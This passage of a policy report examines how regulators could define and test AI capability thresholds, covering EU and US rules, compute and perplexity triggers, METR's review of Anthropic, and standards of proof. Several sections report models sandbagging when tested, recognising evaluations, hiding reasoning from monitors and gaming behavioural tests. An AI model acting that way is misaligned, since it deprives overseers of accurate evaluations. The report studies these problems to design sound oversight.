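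A developer that objects to a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission still decides which models belong in the higher category, enforces the duties, and can amend the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments veto the change. But its criteria are published, so a developer at least knows what it has to disprove, and the Commission does not appoint the judges who review its decisions.

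The Act's higher category gives little information about what a particular model can do. More specific thresholds appear in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, and to assess which tier each model has reached. The developers therefore write the definitions that matter most for a capability finding, run most of the tests and reach the first conclusion. The AI Office can question that conclusion, but it starts from the developer's definitions.

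It is uncertain how much any of this constrains American companies. *Mapping* sets out several views, one of which is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just add paperwork in Europe. Another is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a signatory would find it too expensive to maintain a version with weaker measures for other markets. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism is the survey's starting point, considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. If the Commission is reluctant to fine an American company, it may also be reluctant to make a finding that would oblige it to consider a fine.

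### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which has become law. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ most in who would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would write the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. One of the bill's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "strong government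 oversight and due process", civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Putting evaluators inside the company addresses a weakness of outside testing, which is that a developer can withhold its best tools and unreleased models. It also puts the standards, the tests and the decision to block in one department, much as the June export controls did. Another provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring how much more capable one model is than the last, which is harder than deciding whether a model can perform a stated task.

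Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency power would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Staffing could cause further delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal that also depended on CAISI, warned that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model.

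Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. If the evidence is unclear or the regulator is slow, the developer has to wait. Under a system where the government must act to block a model, the developer could release it unless officials acted in time. Licensing therefore gives developers more reason to cooperate with testing, but gives officials less reason to hurry.

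MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would both leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine AI developers under government supervision. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced FRONTIER in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in detail how independent verification organisations could work.

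That text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with less computing may later be able to do what only the largest could do before. The regulator would have to consider such improvements when reviewing the threshold, but it could only raise the number, even though the improvements would most obviously justify lowering it.

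Large developers would choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", assess their models against those thresholds, and decide which models to release. They would also have to publish these rules, follow them, and pay for an independent audit each year. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, helping someone build weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

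A verification organisation would assess only the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks and methods. It would then assess whether the developer's safeguards and practices achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

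That definition leaves a policy choice to a private organisation, which would have to weigh a product's value against the chance that it kills people. Two verifiers could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still reach opposite conclusions. The bill could instead have left the policy choice to the regulator and limited the verifier to determining whether a model had certain capabilities and whether its safeguards worked as described.

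Supporters think competition between verifiers would raise standards. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that developers would avoid verifiers known to be slow or incompetent, and that verifiers would stay rigorous for fear of losing their licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules could not keep up with AI. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

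Competition would reward speed, but it could also reward leniency, because the company being examined chooses its verifier. The July text partly addresses this by providing that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to fill every report with warnings in case they need one later. The penalty would also come only after someone had discovered the failure.

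The market for private verifiers would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five leading American developers and suggested that, with so few, government testing might be both faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. A verifier that lost one of five possible customers over an unwelcome report might lose a fifth of its business or more. The case for private verifiers would be stronger if there were dozens of developers, or if the regulator assigned a verifier to each one.

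Private verifiers would not remove the need for a capable public regulator, because a regulator that cannot assess models itself would struggle to tell whether a confident verifier had been careful. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July bill establishes the new office in a single line among its definitions, yet gives it a long list of rules to write. The official in charge, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would have 180 days to produce most of them.

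OpenAI supports compulsory outside review, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits, but their main demand was that the government, "not AI companies", should set the safety standards. The disagreement is over who defines those standards. An audit can establish that a developer followed its own rules, but if the developer set its threshold too high, a dangerous model will fall below it and still pass the audit.

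### Rules without capability findings

Most other governments are not yet debating this. *Mapping* records the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026. Sixteen had rules or policies in at least three of the four areas it examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where little depends on them. No jurisdiction in the survey outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

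Nearly four times as many of the prohibitions were about what people do with AI as about what AI systems can do. A ban on using AI to produce sexual images of children, for example, can be enforced without a finding on capability, because the authorities need only prove what somebody did. Such laws are easier to write and apply, but they can be used only after somebody has misused a system, which is too late if the misuse is an attack on a power grid.

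This pattern has a practical cause. The survey covers only jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, so their governments must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. They can regulate the hospitals, banks and online platforms that use the models, and most of their rules do so. A few are trying to go further, including Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the survey.

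## Choosing a capability that can be measured and defended

A determining body can only answer the question that lawmakers or contracting parties give it, so designing one starts with writing that question. The European Union's rules are based on how much computing power was used to train a model, and the American order is based on how well a model does on a secret hacking test. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A rule could also take effect when AI has visibly changed something, for example by doing a certain share of AI research.

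A good trigger is precise enough that two competent examiners would reach the same answer, and it measures something close to the danger. It is also hard to game, so a developer cannot easily change the reading without making the model less capable. None of the four kinds of trigger meets all three criteria.

| Trigger | Precision | Closeness to the danger | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, once the law says what to count | Low | Hard to hide, but easy to stay under by training more efficiently |
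| Perplexity | High within one company, poor between companies | Low to moderate | Easy, and costs the developer little |
| Test scores and indices | Moderate, because results depend on test conditions | High for a test of one task, lower for an index | Harder, because a weaker product usually sells less well |
| Observed effects | Low | High, but the effect may come too late | Easy, because the company keeps the records |

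### Training compute

Lawmakers chose training compute largely because developers can count it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute is a guide to a model's capabilities and risks, and that regulators need not measure it again whenever a developer adjusts the model. At the time, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU had set its threshold at 10²⁵.

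A fixed compute threshold meant for a few exceptional systems can end up covering many ordinary ones. The same paper estimated that training compute was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model uses a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 20 months, and ordinary models will cross it later.

A compute threshold can also come to cover too few models, because training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in one year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and could fall below a threshold that covered its equally capable predecessor.

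This has already happened to some extent. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. Some were the most capable models anywhere when they came out, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The AI safety laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ as a threshold, as does the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

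A developer can stay under a compute threshold without cheating by training more efficiently, which it already has reason to do because it saves money. It can also improve a model by other means, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would miss such gains. He also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That turned out to be wrong, but it does not weaken his point about the laws.

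### Perplexity and the proposal for common limits

Perplexity measures what training has achieved instead of what it has consumed, so it takes account of better methods as well as bigger budgets. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An examiner gives the model text it has not seen before and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If there are N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

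log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model, given "I", assigns "really" a probability of 0.5, then assigns "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between roughly two equally likely words. A better model that assigned "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.54 and a perplexity of 1.71.

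On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the other techniques developers use mainly harness it. Perplexity also condenses broad ability into one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do, as 机器之心 summarised the case. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning (RL), later training that rewards good answers and may bring its own risks.

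Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

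A limit of this kind may not last long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a company set a limit 0.03 below its best model's log-perplexity, it would reach that limit in about ten weeks at the new pace, compared with about 16 months at the old one.

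Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not.

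They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A determining body would therefore need to assess human oversight as well as the model, and nobody has proposed a number for the oversight part.

### Models with equal perplexity and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published his company's figures. He praised perplexity as a research tool and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns during RL.

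OpenAI's older models show that a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

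These examples come from an opponent of relying on perplexity, and Anthropic calculated the scores. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found much the same thing in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite coming out almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

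Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress a limit would miss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of each one's base model. He fitted a linear equation that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75).

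If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain. His 19 models span only 18 months, and their developers were free to improve pretraining and later training together. Under a limit, developers would put more money and talent into later training. That might raise the 52 per cent, or later training might gain little without better base models.

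Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. OpenAI, for example, used a sample of its own software code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In the chocolate example, the first model gave the three words a combined probability of 0.1. If another company's model gave them the same probability but its software split them into two tokens, the log-perplexity would be 1.15 instead of 0.77, even though both models predict the words equally well.

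A neutral body could solve most of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokens and got similar results on web pages, code and other text.

Gaming is harder to deal with. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are less obvious. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, add a second training goal, or let the test texts become less like the text the model was trained on. Each would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and customers would not mind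 because they do not buy a model for its loss.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear. For example, a company could have a good technical reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and that would also change the measurement.

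Kaplan expects that limiting perplexity would also lead companies to use smaller base models and much heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous because a flaw in what RL rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, the smallest had a misbehaviour score of 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would keep monitors from reading it.

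Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support OpenAI's proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether the limits are met. They point out that Pachocki did not name one. Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add other measures, including a combined capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the amount of AI research that AI does. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. These evaluators could examine a company's best models before release, when the models may already be speeding up its research.

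### Test scores, indices and observed effects

A test of one task comes closest to measuring the dangers most laws are meant to address. If the danger is that a model will break into networks, an examiner can build test networks and see whether the model breaks into them. A composite index covers more capabilities but measures any particular danger less directly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method also used in many school examinations. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that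 were tested on different benchmarks.

However, the numbers depend on conventions. Epoch AI has put the frontier's progress at about 0.6 units a year on one version of its scale, while Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year on another. Anthropic's version relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. A law that took effect at "150 on the index" would have to specify the version. Even then, one model might reach 150 through mathematics and another through hacking.

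One advantage of an index over perplexity is that a developer that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie about the results, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie. That is true of the model on sale, but a developer could still make the model underperform during the test, and the testing rules have to deal with that.

Basing a trigger on observed effects avoids guessing what a test score means in practice. Many researchers worry that AI will take over the work of building better AI and that people will lose control of the process, so a trigger could depend directly on how much of that work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica's *The Case Against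 a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) argues that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

The share is hard to define, though. If AI writes 95 per cent of the code but people choose every experiment, the share could be 95 per cent or much less, depending on what the examiner counts. A company could also lower it by having employees formally approve decisions that AI has in effect already made. And the share measures what a company lets its models do, which may be less than they can do.

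The evidence is also inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Much of the material had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had read it in full. A determining body with the power to demand documents would obtain more evidence than METR could, but it would still have to interpret it.

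### What rival definitions of AGI leave open

Contracts and public debate often use AGI as a trigger, so a designer may have to judge whether a particular definition of AGI is good enough to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a framework, DAF-AGI, that grades a definition on five criteria of how well it could settle a public dispute. It is meant to reveal choices that the wording hides, such as which humans a system has to outperform.

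The framework then adds a governance audit, which covers who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, who gains from a particular answer, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which made OpenAI's own board the certifier, would have failed most of this audit.

The paper demonstrated its framework on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported it. Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI" scale, which rates performance and breadth separately, placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". By a definition based on the psychology of human intelligence, the models' abilities were very uneven, with a serious weakness in storing long-term memories. François Chollet, who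 created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the models also fell short by that standard. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last position in the paper rejects a yes-or-no answer.

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have since improved enough that some of these answers may have changed. One person also chose the definitions, graded them and ran the demonstration, so nobody knows whether other users would give the same grades. But the definitions would still measure different things, and a determining body told only to decide whether a system is "AGI" would have to choose between them.

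### Rewriting a bad trigger

Consider a law that reads: "A developer must obtain a licence for any AI system with dangerous, human-level hacking ability." It does not say which humans the system must match, how much help it may have, or whether the examiner should test it with its safeguards on. "Dangerous" also hands the policy choice to the determining body. A version that the body could apply might read:

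> A developer must obtain a licence before releasing a model if the determining body finds that the model, with its safeguards switched off, can take full control of at least three of ten test networks. The examiner must build the networks to the specification in the Schedule and keep them secret until the test. The model may make twenty separate attempts on each network and needs to succeed only once. Each attempt may last up to 48 hours and use up to $10,000 of computing power, with no human help once it has begun. The examiner may choose any harness and tools.

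These numbers are illustrative, and lawmakers would have to choose the real ones, because they determine how much risk the law tolerates. The Schedule would describe each network's software, security updates and monitoring, so that the parties don't have to argue about what "well defended" means. Letting the examiner choose the harness and tools avoids the problem in the *Veba* gasoil case, where using a better method than the one named invalidated the result.

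Even with precise wording, the result depends partly on chance. If attempts are independent, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each would pass the three-network mark more than 99 per cent of the time. A model with a 1 per cent chance would pass it about 27 per cent of the time, so it could pass once and fail when retested. The testing rules must say how the body handles such cases.

To decide which models to test, the body can also use the measures that take less work. The law could require developers to submit any model that exceeds a low compute threshold, falls below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts, or scores above a certain level on a named index. It could also let the body call in a model that meets none of these conditions. Overly broad conditions would make the body waste some time on harmless models, but a dangerous model might never reach the examiner if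 the conditions are too narrow.

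## Testing the model and deciding how much proof is enough

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that can complete more than half of the tasks in a defined class, such as taking over test networks built to a published specification. The determining body's examiner draws 200 tasks at random, and the model completes 104 of them, or 52 per cent. This is above the threshold, but the model might have completed only 48 per cent of another 200 tasks, or 60 per cent with a more skilful examiner. The body has to decide whether 104 out of 200 is enough proof to bind the developer.

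### What the examiner needs

The examiner needs access to the model itself, including a version without safeguards. A model that refuses to attack a network fails the task even if it could have succeeded, so a test of the public version would partly measure its refusals. The examiner may also need permission to train the model a little further on similar tasks, which can bring out abilities that instructions alone do not.

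The tasks have to stay secret until the test. If 20 of the 200 had leaked and the model had memorised their answers, it would have solved only 84 of the other 180, or 47 per cent, and should have failed instead of passing.

Internal records show what the developer already knows. If its engineers got the model to score 60 per cent on similar tasks, the examiner's 52 per cent probably reflects a weaker harness. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied on several such sources, which METR listed as internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff who used the model.

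Developers have reasons to hold these records back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A determining body therefore needs the power to demand documents, question employees under oath and run the model on its own terms, with penalties for refusal. It should also be able to draw an adverse inference, as courts do when they presume that a document a party destroyed or withheld would have hurt that party's case.

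### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest recent trial of what outsiders can learn without such powers took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about fifteen interviews and examine data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

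The data included test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it also included the dates when most employees could first use a model. Public launches do not reveal those dates. But METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

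Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

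If a law had taken effect at "twice the historical rate", these results would not have settled whether Anthropic was over the threshold. A similar dispute arose over the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

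The public can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. It redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions to another Anthropic report justified on balance. This time it reported Anthropic's explanation that the details could help other developers speed up, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

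A committee of British MPs asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and said Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He gave the company a week to do so.

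Byrne's distinction is the right one for a determining body, which could see everything and publish only part of it. The developer would still get a fair hearing, because most of the secret evidence would be its own. Secrecy is more troubling in the American benchmarking process, where the government keeps the test from the developer. But the public would have to trust the determining body, so someone independent of it and the developer should be able to read the full file.

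Voluntary access also makes evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices since October with access to internal tools, but that the company can still require redactions.

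OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, signed in November, set a useful limit on redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of the assessors, Apollo Research, on the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A body with legal powers could take the employee's statement as evidence. Mowshowitz considers the agreements a good start, but short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

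### How much 104 out of 200 proves

Even with perfect access, the examiner sees the model attempt only a sample of the possible tasks. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the model's true success rate because of the luck of the draw. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The score is therefore 52 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 45 to 59 per cent, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the threshold.

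To calculate the probability that the true rate is above 50 per cent, the body needs a prior, which is what it believed about the rate before the test. A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Updating it on 104 successes and 96 failures gives a beta distribution with parameters 105 and 97, and a probability of about 71 per cent that the true rate is above 50 per cent. The model is therefore more likely than not to be over the threshold, but the evidence falls well short of a 95 per cent standard.

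The developer might object to the flat prior if its previous model had scored only 30 per cent. A rival might point to a similar model that scored 65 per cent. Both scores are relevant evidence, but the testing rules should fix the prior before the test so that neither side can choose the one that suits it afterwards.

More tasks would narrow the uncertainty. To pass a one-sided 95 per cent test, a score must be at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. The standard error at a true rate of 50 per cent is 0.5/√n, so an observed score of 52 per cent passes only if:

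n ≥ (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,700

If each task cost $10,000 in computing power, the test would cost about $17 million instead of $2 million. A model scoring 51 per cent would need about 6,800 tasks. Some models will always be too close to the threshold for any affordable test to settle the result, so the law has to provide for doubtful cases.

These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the 200 tasks came in 20 groups of ten similar networks, and a model that broke into one network in a group tended to break into the others. With a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the 200 tasks would provide as much information as about 71 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 40 to 64 per cent, and the probability that the model was over the threshold would fall to 63 per cent.

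### Better elicitation

Now suppose the examiner gives the same model a better harness, and it solves 120 of 200 fresh tasks. The score is 60 per cent, the interval runs from about 53 to 67, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 50 per cent is 99.8 per cent. The result is no longer in doubt, although the model has not changed. The body should rely on the later result, because the legal test is what the model can do, and the earlier harness limited its performance.

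The examiner cannot try many harnesses and report only the best score, though. If the model's true success rate were 48 per cent with each of ten harnesses, the best of ten independent runs would score about 53 per cent on average, by luck. It is fairer to choose the harness using practice tasks, then run it once on hidden ones.

Nobody can prove that a better harness does not exist, so the rules need to set a stopping point. For example, the examiner could stop when a fixed budget runs out, or when a set number of further improvements have each added less than a point to the score on practice tasks. The developer should have to hand over its own best harness before the examiner starts.

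### What a low score means

A model may also score below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research showed in 2024 that some models would deliberately underperform when told that a high score would have consequences they had reason to avoid. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to a summary by PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that awareness of being tested could weaken such assessments. Those assessments examined the model's behaviour, but the same awareness could affect a test of its abilities. The developer can also rig a test to produce a low score, as some carmakers did in emissions tests.

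Suppose the model had solved only 80 tasks. Taken at face value, 40 per cent means that the chance of its being over the threshold is only about 0.2 per cent. But suppose the body thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the test failed to bring out the model's true ability, and that in this case the model is as likely as not to be over the threshold. The overall probability is then:

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.002 ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

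Running thousands more tasks would hardly reduce this number, because most of the doubt is about whether the test works at all. The body would learn more by comparing the score with internal records, such as the model's results in the developer's own tests and the work that employees trust it to do. A model that fails the body's test but handles similar jobs inside the company is probably sandbagging or badly elicited. If the records match the score and a second team also fails to raise it, the 10 per cent doubt should shrink.

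The doubt is greatest where researchers have no agreed test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' good results on behavioural tests may only mean that their models have learned to game the tests. A determining body has reason to begin with narrow capabilities whose successes an examiner can observe, such as breaking into a test network, because these leave clearer evidence than a model's intentions do.

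### Choosing the standard of proof

The standard of proof is how likely the model must be to have crossed the threshold before the body finds that it has. The body can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a finding that the model is over the threshold when it isn't, and the resulting harm, C1, includes lost sales and delays to useful products. A miss is a finding that the model is below the threshold when it is above, and the resulting harm, C2, includes damage that a licence might have prevented.

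Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. If the body finds that it is, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C1. If the body finds that it is not, the expected cost is p × C2. The finding that the model is over the threshold is the cheaper one when:

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

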